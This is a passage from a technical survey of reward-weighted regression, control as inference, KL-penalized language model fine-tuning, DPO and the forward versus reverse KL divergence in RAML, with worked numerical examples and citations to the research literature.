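The rewards in this problem have no lower limit, so no constant shift makes them all positive. Peters and Schaal used an exponential instead:

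u(r) = τ × exp(−τ × r)

This formula gives the largest weights to the smallest values of r, so r acts as a cost here. After each round, the algorithm resets τ to one divided by the weighted average cost. As the robot improves, the costs fall, τ rises and the weights separate good commands from mediocre ones more sharply. In a small test with a one-dimensional state and action, this adaptive version learned four times as fast as a fixed transformation and avoided some local optima. However, the EM proof now guarantees progress on the transformed reward, which changes whenever τ does, not on the original reward.

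Peters and Schaal tested the method on two simulated arms. Each arm first moved randomly under a simple controller to gather initial data, then practised with its own noisy commands. An arm with three joints learned to trace a figure of eight in about two hours of simulated practice, with commands almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones. An arm with seven joints took about six hours and followed the path nearly as well, but its commands were further from the optimum. Peters and Schaal considered gradient methods too slow for this kind of online learning but did not test one on the arms, so the experiment is evidence that their method works, but not that it is faster.

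Kober and Peters extended the approach from single moments to whole trials with PoWER (policy learning by weighting exploration with the returns). The survey *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2026) describes PoWER as especially well suited to motor tasks that robots learn through repeated trials. Le Roux noted that PoWER uses the same lower bound as the earlier methods, and that his own method, which repeatedly refits the policy to one batch of samples, is an iterated version of PoWER.

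PoWER needs a fixed trial length, which can be hard to choose. Vlassis, Toussaint and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Model-free Robot Control by a Monte Carlo EM Algorithm*, instead drew each trial's length at random, which extends the method to tasks with no natural end. They used the extended method to teach a real two-wheeled robot to recover its balance after a push from its own motors. Five rounds of EM were enough, though learning started from hand-tuned settings and reused old trials with importance weights.

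### When transformed rewards make things worse

Peters and Schaal wanted to transform rewards without changing which policy is best, and they expected a positive function that preserves the order of the rewards to do this. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, an average of 2/3. If the weight is 3 to the power of the reward, the safe action gets a weight of 3 and the risky action gets an average weight of (1/3) × 9 + (2/3) × 1, or about 3.67, so training favours the risky action despite its lower average reward.

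When the policy starts from an even split, one round with the transformed weights raises the risky action's probability to 0.55 and lowers the expected reward from 0.83 to 0.82. One round with the plain rewards instead lowers that probability to 0.40 and raises the expected reward to 0.87.

This seems to contradict another result of Ghosh and colleagues, who prove that weighting by any positive, increasing function of the return gives a target at least as good as the current policy. The results are consistent because that target is a distribution over both actions and outcomes. In the counterexample, the target has an expected reward of 1.35, but only because it makes lucky payoffs far more common than they really are. The policy controls the action but not the odds of each payoff, so the projection loses all of the gain. Plain rewards avoid this problem because the odds of each payoff for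 a given action are the same under the old and new policies, so they cancel from the ratio in the proof.

An increasing transformation of the reward can change which action is best only when an action's reward is random rather than fixed, for example because the judge is inconsistent or chance affects the task's outcome.

### When the rounds lead to the best policy

Monotonic improvement alone could end anywhere, as the two switches showed. Štrupl and colleagues proved that reward-weighted regression with plain rewards reaches the global optimum under fairly strict conditions. If the policy can take any form, a complete fit has the solution

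π_new(a | s) = π_t(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the current policy takes in state s. Their first result is that no state's value ever falls from one round to the next. The value rises strictly in any state where the policy's actions differ in Q, for the same variance reason as in Proposition 5.

The values keep rising but can't exceed a fixed limit, so they settle. For a worse action a and a better action b in the same state s, each round multiplies the odds of a against b by Q(s, a) / Q(s, b). Once the values have settled, this ratio stays below 1, so the probability of a goes to zero. The resulting policy always picks an action with the highest value, which makes it optimal in this setting.

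The theorem assumes that:

- every reward is positive, if necessary after a constant shift;
- the initial policy gives every action some probability in every state;
- the policy has no function approximation, meaning that it can set its probabilities in each state independently of all other states;
- each round uses the exact values of the current policy, which amounts to unlimited fresh data;
- later rewards count for less than earlier ones. (An appendix discusses tasks that end without such discounting.)

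With finitely many states and actions, convergence is linear, so the gap to the best value eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. The factor depends on how close the second-best action is to the best. In the running example, B earns half as much as C, and the gap roughly halves in each late round. Adding 10 to the rewards makes the second-best reward 12 against 14, and the gap then shrinks by only about a seventh per round. Coming within 0.04 of the best reward takes 8 rounds with the original rewards and 34 with the increased ones.

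With a continuous range of actions, there may be no second-best action, because other actions can have rewards arbitrarily close to the best. Štrupl and colleagues give an example in which the reward rises evenly from 1 to 2 across the range and the policy starts out uniform. After n rounds, the gap to the optimum is about 2/n. They also ran the exact update from 100 random starting policies in a small grid of four rooms, and it approached the optimum smoothly.

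Their linear rate holds only after enough rounds, and the proof doesn't determine how many. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, analysed the same update under another name and counted rounds from the start. Scale the rewards of a one-step problem to lie between 0 and 1. Let D be the initial probability of the best action and E the ratio of the best reward to the second best. The gap is then at most ε after

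log[ (1 − D) / (D × ε) ] / log E

rounds. For the example, with D = 0.1, E = 2 and ε = 0.01 (or 0.04 on the original scale), this comes to 10 rounds, against the 8 actually needed. If the best answer had started at one in a million, the figure would be 27. A rare answer therefore costs surprisingly few rounds, so long as each round uses exact averages.

Brun and Sun's guarantee is weaker for discounted tasks with many steps, where the number of rounds can grow as a power of 1/ε. They also relax two of the conditions. If the initial policy rules out some actions, training converges to the best policy that uses only the remaining ones. Rewards may be zero, but the policy can't improve in a state from which the initial policy never earns any reward.

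### Which conditions a language model breaks

A language model that answers single prompts meets some of these conditions but violates most of the others. It meets some because its vocabulary is finite, softmax gives every token nonzero probability, and the next state is the text so far plus one more token.

A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so it can't set the probabilities for one prompt independently of the rest. The EM proof still holds on average. If the reward-weighted log-likelihood, averaged over all prompts and their possible responses, rises, then the expected reward over those prompts also rises, though it may fall on some of them. But convergence to a global optimum is no longer guaranteed, and Štrupl and colleagues expect a local optimum at best once the policy uses function approximation. Two years earlier, Peng and colleagues had found that reward-weighted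 regression performed poorly with neural networks.

The trainer also has only a limited number of samples. In ten draws from the example's starting policy, there is a 35% chance that C never appears. A complete fit to those draws would give C probability zero, so later rounds would never sample it. For a response with probability one in a million, the 27 rounds above are of little practical help, because the model would need about a million draws to produce it once. Fitting a small sample closely can also raise the log-likelihood of those responses without raising it on the whole target, and the proof covers only increases on the whole target.

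Stopping the fit early limits this damage, and most language model training does stop early. Wang and colleagues list several methods that fine-tune a model on its own filtered or weighted responses and refresh those responses only occasionally, including STaR, ReST and the rejection sampling stage of Llama 2. They point out that the argument of Štrupl and colleagues relies on exact fits and doesn't carry over directly. For softmax policies choosing from a fixed list, they show that the gain from a round is on the order of η × s × d² or d, whichever is smaller, where d is the remaining gap in expected reward, s is the number of gradient steps in the round and η is the learning rate. More steps therefore help until s reaches about 1/(η × d), after which further fitting of the same samples gains little. These results still assume exact averages.

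Old samples also weaken the guarantee, because the bound compares the new policy with the one that produced the samples, not with the latest one. Suppose the model has already reached (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), with an expected reward of 3.5, and the trainer then fits it completely to the target computed from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The resulting policy is better than the one that produced the samples, as the bound guarantees, but its expected reward is only 2.125. Štrupl and colleagues left training on all past data to future work, noting that it needs corrections such as importance sampling.

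Finally, the proof requires nonnegative weights, but language model trainers often subtract a baseline. Subtracting the average reward of 1.6 gives A a weight of −0.6. The trainer can then raise the weighted log-likelihood without limit by pushing A's probability towards zero, so a complete fit no longer exists. The inequality behind Proposition 6 also reverses for every response with a negative weight, so the weighted log-likelihood is no longer a lower bound on expected reward.

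## Can reward maximization be treated as probabilistic inference?

Reward maximization is a form of Bayesian inference when the objective penalizes departures from a reference policy. The equivalence is exact when a model writes a single answer, which is why it matters for language models. It needs a correction when chance affects what happens after an action, and it doesn't help an agent explore an environment whose rewards are still unknown.

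Treating reward maximization as probabilistic inference is known as control as inference. Like Dayan and Hinton's proof, it converts an answer's reward into a probability of "success", but that probability is exponential in the reward rather than proportional to it.

### Conditioning on success

Let O be 1 if a response succeeds and 0 if it fails, with

p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y))

A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting 4 from the example's rewards gives −3, −2 and 0. Suppose the model draws an answer from its starting policy, which serves as the reference policy π_ref, and we learn only that the answer succeeded. By Bayes' rule, each answer's posterior probability is its prior probability times its chance of success, divided by the sum of these products over all answers.

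| Answer | Reference policy | Chance of success | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.587 |

On the original scale, the posterior has an expected reward of about 3.0, against 1.6 for the reference policy. With a temperature β, which is 1 here, the general formula is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

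where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the exponentially tilted target.

Subtracting 4 from every reward didn't affect the tilted target, because it multiplied every exponential by the same factor, which dividing by Z cancels. Adding 10 to every reward did change the reward-weighted target, leaving it close to the current policy. Scaling the rewards does change the tilted target, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

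Conditioning on success also gives a way to sample from the target without training. The sampler draws an answer from the reference policy, accepts it with probability equal to its chance of success, and otherwise draws again. In the example, this takes about six draws per accepted answer. The number grows quickly when good answers are rare, so developers usually train a policy to approximate the target instead.

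Dayan and Hinton's procedure repeats its update until the policy stops changing, whereas control as inference conditions on success only once, so worse answers keep some probability. Conditioning again, with the posterior as the new prior, would give the target for β = 0.5.

### The same target from a KL penalty

The second route starts from an objective that has no success variable. Choose the policy that maximizes

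F(π) = (expected reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Taking logarithms in the definition of the tilted target gives r(y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z. When we substitute this for the reward in F, the reference policy cancels:

F(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so the maximizer is the posterior from the table. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity for language model training. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same maximizer by setting the derivative of F to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1.

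At β = 1, the reference policy scores 1.60 on this objective, and a policy that always answers C scores 4 − 2.30 = 1.70. The tilted target scores 3.00 − 0.77 = 2.23. The temperature controls how much divergence the trainer accepts for a given gain in reward:

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.563 | 0.311 | 0.127 | 1.69 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.321 | 0.290 | 2.19 | 0.16 |
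| 1 | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.935 | 3.86 | 1.95 |

Plain reward maximization is the limit as β goes to zero. The exponential form is specific to this penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that penalizing KL(π_ref ‖ π) gives a different optimum. In the example at β = 1, that optimum is about (0.19, 0.14, 0.67).

### From planning problems to reinforcement learning

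The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* traces it to Cooper and Shachter, who replaced the reward in decision problems with a random variable, so that maximizing reward meant maximizing the likelihood of a desired observation. Toussaint and Storkey extended this to tasks with no fixed length in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (2006). They imagined that the task stops after T steps with probability (1 − γ) × γᵀ and that the agent sees a reward of 1 or 0 only at that point. The probability of seeing a 1 is then (1 − γ) times the usual discounted return, in which a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ.

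The probability of success is proportional to reward in this model, so maximizing the likelihood is the same as maximizing the expected return, with no KL penalty. Toussaint and Storkey did this with expectation-maximization. In a maze of 100 × 100 cells where a fifth of the moves did not go as intended, their planner needed less computation than two standard methods. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the saving came from ignoring parts of the maze the agent was unlikely to visit from its starting point, and the standard methods could do something similar.

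The exponential came from control theory. In a class of problems that Todorov introduced in 2007, the controller directly chooses the probabilities of the next state and is penalized for departing from the "free" dynamics, which describe how the system moves when left alone. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) showed that the whole cost of controlling such a system is a KL divergence. The best distribution over trajectories is the free dynamics multiplied by exp(−cost) and renormalized, which is the tilted target with the free dynamics as the reference. A method Kappen published in 2005 for continuous systems with Gaussian noise is a special case.

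Treating control problems as inference lets researchers solve them with approximate inference algorithms. Kappen and colleagues tested this on a block-stacking task. Exact inference for 4 blocks, 6 positions and 11 time steps needed about 15 gigabytes of memory, while an approximate method handled 40 blocks on 8 positions.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, brought these strands together for reinforcement learning. Levine gives every time step its own success variable, with probability exp(r(s, a)) for taking action a in state s. Conditioning on success at every step gives

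p(trajectory | success) ∝ p(trajectory) × exp(total reward)

Here p(trajectory) is the probability of the trajectory under a uniform reference policy, which makes all actions equally likely. The KL penalty then becomes an entropy bonus, which is why this branch of the field is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

### Why exact inference is over-optimistic

An agent needs a policy, not just a distribution over trajectories. Levine obtains one by working backwards from the last step and computing how likely success is from each state and action. Let Q(s, a) be the logarithm of that probability after action a, and V(s) the logarithm of its total over the available actions. If the next state s′ is certain, then

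Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

This is the standard recursion for planning, with a softened maximum over actions. If the next state is random, exact inference gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp(V(s′)) ]

The average of an exponential depends mostly on the best outcomes, so a small chance of a very good state can outweigh a large chance of a terrible one.

Štrupl and colleagues' counterexample shows the effect. The safe action always earns 1, while the risky action earns 2 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.67. At β = 1, exact inference assigns the risky action a value of log(e²/3 + 2/3), about 1.14, above the safe action's 1. If both actions start with probability 0.5, the posterior probability of the risky action is 0.54, and the expected reward falls from 0.83 to 0.82.

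The error comes from conditioning on success, which changes the probability of everything random in the trajectory, including luck. Among successful trajectories with the risky action, the gamble pays off 79% of the time instead of 33%. The resulting policy would suit an agent that could influence its own luck. (In Todorov's problems the controller really does choose the transition probabilities, so there the exact posterior is the right answer.)

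Levine's repair uses variational inference, which approximates a posterior by the closest distribution in a restricted family. The family here contains only trajectory distributions that keep the true dynamics, so the policy is all that can change. Jensen's inequality then gives, up to a constant,

log p(success) ≥ E[ sum over t of r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) ]

The dynamics appear in both the posterior and its approximation, so they cancel in the bound and leave reward plus entropy. Maximizing the bound replaces log E[exp(V(s′))] with the ordinary average E[V(s′)]. The risky action is then worth 0.67, its probability falls to 0.42, and the expected reward rises to 0.86.

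When a language model writes a single answer, the dynamics are deterministic, so exact and variational inference agree if the same response always gets the same reward. They differ when scoring is inconsistent or when the model interacts with tools or people whose replies it can't predict. In those cases, KL-penalized training corresponds to variational inference as long as the penalty covers only the model's own tokens. Weighting whole trajectories by their exponentiated return instead trains the model to imitate the exact posterior, which favors high-return trajectories even when the return was due to luck.

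### Does inference tell an agent what to explore?

Levine lists a natural exploration strategy as one of the framework's advantages, because an entropy bonus keeps the agent trying different actions. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that this kind of exploration ignores what the agent doesn't know.

In their main example, an agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, which the agent considers equally likely. All other actions give slightly less than 1. A single try of action 2 reveals which reward it gives, so an agent with many rounds ahead should try it at once. Half the time, the agent gets 3 less on that try than it would from action 1, an average loss of 1.5. Otherwise, it gets 1 more than it would from action 1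 in every round from then on.

The usual form of control as inference replaces an unknown reward with its average under the agent's current beliefs, which is 0 for action 2. With 100 actions and a temperature of 0.1, the tilted policy picks action 2 about once in two million rounds. A higher temperature makes it pick action 2 more often, but only by making all its choices more random. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that even at the best temperature, the loss grows in proportion to the number of actions, N. Thompson sampling draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. Its average loss is 2, regardless of the number of actions.

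Their proposed repair is K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018. It makes the chance of success exponential in an action's true long-run value, then averages over the agent's beliefs about that value. At a temperature of 0.1, K-learning gives action 2 a value of about 1.93, and with 100 actions the agent picks it 99% of the time. In the version that O'Donoghue and colleagues work out, the best temperature is also about 0.1, and the agent picks action 2 with probability 0.94. Seeing the reward removes the agent's uncertainty, so it takes the best action from then on.

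K-learning uses the same logarithm of an average exponential that made exact inference over-optimistic about random dynamics. That optimism keeps reducing the agent's reward because random outcomes are drawn anew each time, whereas optimism about an unknown but fixed reward does so only until the agent has learned its true value.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also ran DeepSea, a grid in which an agent finds the only reward by moving right at every step, with a small penalty each time. Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from Levine's framework, needed a number of episodes that grew exponentially with the size of the grid. K-learning and Thompson sampling worked on much larger grids, both with lookup tables and with neural networks. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms from the inference framework can perform extremely well where exploration isn't the bottleneck, but they dispute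 that the framework's "posterior" measures how likely an action is to be optimal, given what the agent has seen.

A correct posterior can also fail if the agent applies it one step at a time. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a chain of L states whose last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In every earlier state, the agent can leave or continue for a tiny penalty. Continuing is optimal with probability 1/2 in each state, and an agent that continues with that probability at each step needs on the order of 2ᴸ episodes to reach the end. If the agent also conditions on its earlier actions having been optimal, then after one step forward it assumes the final reward is +1 and keeps going, so it reaches the end in two episodes on average.

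Calculating that conditional probability generally takes too much computation, so Tarbouriech and colleagues developed an approximation called VAPOR. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version of VAPOR matched the peak score of a standard agent with about half as much play. *EUBRL* (2025) instead adds an uncertainty variable to Levine's success variable, so that the agent relies less on its reward estimates early on.

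The problem takes a simpler form for language models, because the dynamics are known and only the rewards of untried responses are unknown. Suppose the reference policy gives the correct answer to a prompt a probability of one in a million, the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other, and β is 0.05. The tilted target gives the correct answer a probability of 99.8%, but a trainer who samples from the reference policy will hardly ever see it. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points out that common algorithms such as PPO make no progress when the starting model almost never produces a rewarded response.

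### KL-penalized training as a Bayesian update

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to maximize that reward minus β × KL(policy ‖ reference), where the reference is the model before this stage. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that viewing this training as Bayesian inference explains the KL penalty. Training with the penalty makes the policy approximate a posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

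Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximizing reward without a KL term makes models degenerate, while methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning give results comparable to KL-penalized training. They therefore attribute the success of KL-penalized training to matching a distribution rather than maximizing reward.

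The first premise looks weaker now than it did in 2022. As *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, some recent methods for training on checkable answers drop the penalty to allow larger changes in the policy, although other work finds that a well-designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good. The starting model and the training procedure, rather than a posterior, then determine how varied the trained policy's correct answers are.

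A penalty doesn't guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound on the share of the tilted target that goes to the best of several solution strategies. In the example at β = 0.25, the bound implies that C gets at least 99.7% of the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the lack of variety to the direction of the KL divergence that such training minimizes, which the next section examines.

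The posterior is a real one in one of Korbak and colleagues' examples, where the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. "Success" then means being inoffensive, and at β = 1 the target is the distribution of the reference model's inoffensive texts. Halving β squares the probability, as if two independent judges had each approved the text. Most rewards don't correspond to the probability of any event, so Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) more strictly requires the update to be an exact posterior under a single joint distribution. Even then, the posterior determines the rewards only up to a baseline.

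Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on settings such as β. They also don't explain why, in earlier experiments, reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The tilted target suggests a partial explanation. If the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the expected reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly σ × √(2 × KL). This accounts for the pattern only if training passes close to the tilted targets for successively lower values of β, which the derivation does not guarantee.

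### From the closed form to DPO

The formula for the tilted target became a training method in its own right with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require summing over all possible responses, but comparing two responses to the same prompt does not require Z(x). In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels from this difference. In the example at β = 1, the log-ratio is 1.77 for C and −0.23 for B. The difference is 2, which equals C's reward of 4 minus B's reward of 2, and the model predicts that people prefer C 88% of the time.

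DPO therefore trains the policy directly on the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it minimizes

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Each update adds the score function of the preferred response and subtracts that of the rejected one, with the same weight on both. The weight is largest when the policy's implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order. DPO thus belongs to the family of weighted log-likelihood updates, with weights of both signs, and it needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples during training. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it controlled the sentiment of texts better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

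Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy, so the cancellation of Z(x) in DPO doesn't change that policy. But the formula holds only at the optimum, and the match to human choices holds only if those choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Fan similarly cautions that, for KL-penalized training in general, the closed form describes the optimal policy, which practical algorithms may not reach.

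## Does it matter which direction of the KL divergence is minimized?

If the model can match its target exactly and training converges, the direction doesn't affect the final policy. It does affect the policy during training, and it also affects the final policy when the model can't represent the target. Maximum likelihood minimizes the forward KL, KL(target ‖ policy), which spreads the policy over everything the target makes likely. Regularized reward maximization minimizes the reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ target), which tends to concentrate the policy on one part of the target. The direction also determines whether the training samples come from the target or from the model.

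### Partial credit for near misses

In translation and speech recognition, the training data contain a correct output y* for every input. Maximum likelihood raises the probability of y* and treats all other outputs as equally wrong, whether they differ from it by one word or by twenty. Norouzi and colleagues wanted training to give near misses some credit. Their method, reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), replaces the single correct output with a distribution that they call the exponentiated payoff distribution:

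q(y) = exp( r(y, y*) / τ ) / Z

The reward r(y, y*) measures how close y is to the correct output. It can be the negative edit distance, where edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The distribution q is the previous section's exponentially tilted target with a uniform reference policy. In the running example, with C as the correct output and τ = 1, q assigns a probability of 0.042 to A, 0.114 to B and 0.844 to C.

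RAML repeatedly draws an output from q and trains the model to imitate it. As the temperature τ approaches zero, q puts all its probability on y*, and RAML becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

### One target, two directions

The reward-maximizing counterpart of RAML looks for the policy with the highest value of

G(π) = (expected reward under π) + τ × H(π)

H(π), the entropy, is the average of −log π(y | x) over the policy's own outputs, and it is largest when all outputs are equally likely. Up to a constant, this is the KL-penalized objective of the previous section with a uniform reference policy, so the same substitution gives

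G(π) = τ log Z − τ × KL(π ‖ q)

Maximizing G therefore means minimizing the reverse KL to q. RAML maximizes the likelihood of samples from q, so it minimizes the forward KL to the same q. Both objectives have their optimum at π = q.

The updates are quite different, though:

- RAML: sum over y of q(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)
- Maximizing G: sum over y of π(y | x) × [ r(y) − τ log π(y | x) ] × ∇ log π(y | x)

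(Norouzi and colleagues print the second gradient without the term −τ log π, which comes from the entropy.) RAML gives every sample a weight of 1 and draws samples from a fixed distribution, so a separate process can prepare them while the model trains. Maximizing G requires new samples from a policy that changes at every step, and random outputs from an untrained model rarely earn any reward. Earlier attempts to train sequence models on expected reward all started from a model trained by maximum likelihood, while Norouzi and colleagues started RAML from random parameters.

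From the starting policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), RAML moves the logits along (−0.56, −0.19, +0.74), which is the target minus the policy. Maximizing G moves them along (−0.59, +0.21, +0.38), so B's probability rises at first, even though it must eventually fall from 0.3 to 0.114. The difference is much larger when the best answer is rare. If C started at a probability of one in a million, RAML would still raise its logit by 0.84, but maximizing G would raise it by only about 0.000016, because the policy would almost never produce C.

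Norouzi and colleagues also derive the gap between the two divergences. Write the policy as a softmax of s/τ, so that s(y) plays the same part in the policy as r(y) does in the target. Then

KL(π ‖ q) = KL(q ‖ π) + [ Var_a(s − r) − Var_b(s − r) ] / (4τ²)

Here Var_a and Var_b are variances of s(y) − r(y) under two distributions between π and q, with a in the half nearer the policy and b in the half nearer the target. The formula doesn't specify their exact positions. As the policy approaches the target, s − r becomes nearly constant and both variances vanish. In the example, the reverse KL (1.67) and the forward KL (1.58) are close, yet the two updates push B in opposite directions, so a small gap between the divergences doesn't mean that training will behave similarly. Norouzi and colleagues suggested adding the variance terms to RAML, which would in principle recover the regularized expected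 reward, but they didn't try it.

### When the model can't match the target

The values and gradients of the two directions agree near the target. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the gradients are equal to first order there, so a model that starts close to a target it can represent learns in the same way under either direction.

Hinton's two switches are an example of a model that can't represent the target. Suppose the reward is 1 if both switches end up in the same position and 0 if they differ, and τ = 0.25. The target has two modes, one with both switches open and one with both closed, and each has a probability of 49%. The model sets each switch independently, so it can't make them match without favouring one position.

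| | Both open | Both closed | Different | Expected reward | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Best forward fit | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| Best reverse fit | 0.958 | 0.0005 | 0.042 | 0.96 | 3.09 | 0.67 |

Forward KL is large when the policy rarely produces something that the target often produces, so the policy that minimizes it covers both modes. It can only do this by opening each switch half the time, and half of its trials then get no reward. Reverse KL is large when the policy often produces something that the target rarely produces. A policy that minimizes it keeps both switches open nearly all the time, or both closed nearly all the time, depending on where training starts. A model that chose the two words of a city's name independently would face the same problem. If New York and Los Angeles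 were equally likely, a model that minimized forward KL would write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

Roboticists call the two fits the moment projection (forward KL) and the information projection (reverse KL). Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that the moment projection averages over modes, while the information projection concentrates on one. The moment projection is often easier to compute because it only requires maximizing likelihood. Its weakness is the averaging, which led Peters and Schaal to use a separate controller for each small region.

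Zucchet and Linderman prove exactly how much minimizing forward KL spreads out a model with a softmax output layer. At a stationary point of training, the model's average entropy equals the target's entropy plus the remaining forward KL. The switches satisfy the same identity, 1.386 = 0.783 + 0.603. The result also covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, because both minimize forward KL from the distribution that produced the data. A model that fits its training data poorly therefore ends up more uncertain than that distribution, not overconfident.

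Reverse KL has no such guarantee. It usually lowers entropy, but if the target is spread out enough, its best fit is spread out as well. In the switches example, the best reverse fit also opens each switch half the time when τ is 0.5 or higher. Zucchet and Linderman found a similar reversal in a toy language model when it had too many contexts to memorize or when the target distributions were too diffuse. They didn't see it, on average, in experiments with full-sized language models. "Mode seeking" is thus a tendency of reverse KL that depends on the target and the model.

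### Speech and translation

Norouzi and colleagues tested RAML on TIMIT, a standard set of speech recordings that the model has to transcribe as sequences of sounds. The error rate, averaged over four training runs per setting, fell from 22.18% with maximum likelihood to 19.89% with RAML at τ = 0.9. At this temperature, almost every training output contained deliberate errors, commonly five to nine edits in a sequence of 20 sounds. Lower temperatures, which left more of the outputs intact, helped less, and performance was also worse above 0.9.

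On the WMT'14 English–French translation task, which has 36 million sentence pairs, RAML raised the average BLEU score from 36.50 to 36.91 at temperature τ = 0.85. This gain is small, since BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. RAML beat the baseline at all five temperatures, but the scores come from the test set, so reporting the best of the five slightly overstates its gain.

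Both experiments compared RAML only with maximum likelihood, not with a policy-gradient method. They show that training on near misses can help, but not whether forward KL works better than reverse KL.

RAML also depends on having the correct output. To sample from q, the trainer chooses how many edits to make, accounting for the number of outputs at each distance, and then makes that many random edits to y*. This works because the reward is a distance from a known answer. A program that checks solutions to maths problems can score any response, but it can't produce good ones. *Beyond Mode Collapse* identifies this as the obstacle to forward KL in language model training. The trainer could instead sample from the policy and weight each response by q(y) / π(y | x). In the running example, C would then appear in one draw out of ten, with a weight of 8.4. The average update is correct, but training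 can still use a good response only if the policy samples it.

### What does RAML learn to predict?

RAML's target depends on the correct output, yet the model sees only the input. If the data contain several correct outputs for the same input, it isn't obvious what the model should converge to, or why its predictions should score better than those of maximum likelihood. Ma, Yin and colleagues take up these questions in *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction*. They define a different target, in which each candidate output z has a probability proportional to

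exp( E[ r(z, Y) ] / τ )

where the average runs over the correct outputs Y that people might give for this input. The most probable output under this distribution is the one with the highest average reward, which statisticians call the Bayes decision.

Suppose 40% of translators would write sentence S, 30% would write T, and 30% would write T′, a close variant of T. An output scores 1 if it matches a translator's sentence exactly, 0.8 if one is T and the other is T′, and 0 otherwise. A model trained by maximum likelihood learns these percentages, so its most probable output is S. But S scores 0.4 on average, while T scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54.

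RAML averages the exponentiated rewards instead of exponentiating the average reward, so it only approximates the Bayes decision. If S, T and T′ are the only possible outputs, RAML's target at τ = 0.5 still gives S a higher probability than T, 0.36 compared with 0.32. At τ = 1, it slightly favours T. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' proof that the KL divergence between the two targets is at most 2R/τ for rewards between 0 and R. However, a very high temperature makes all outputs almost equally likely, so the model learns little about which is best. When every input appears with only one correct output, the two methods have the same training target.

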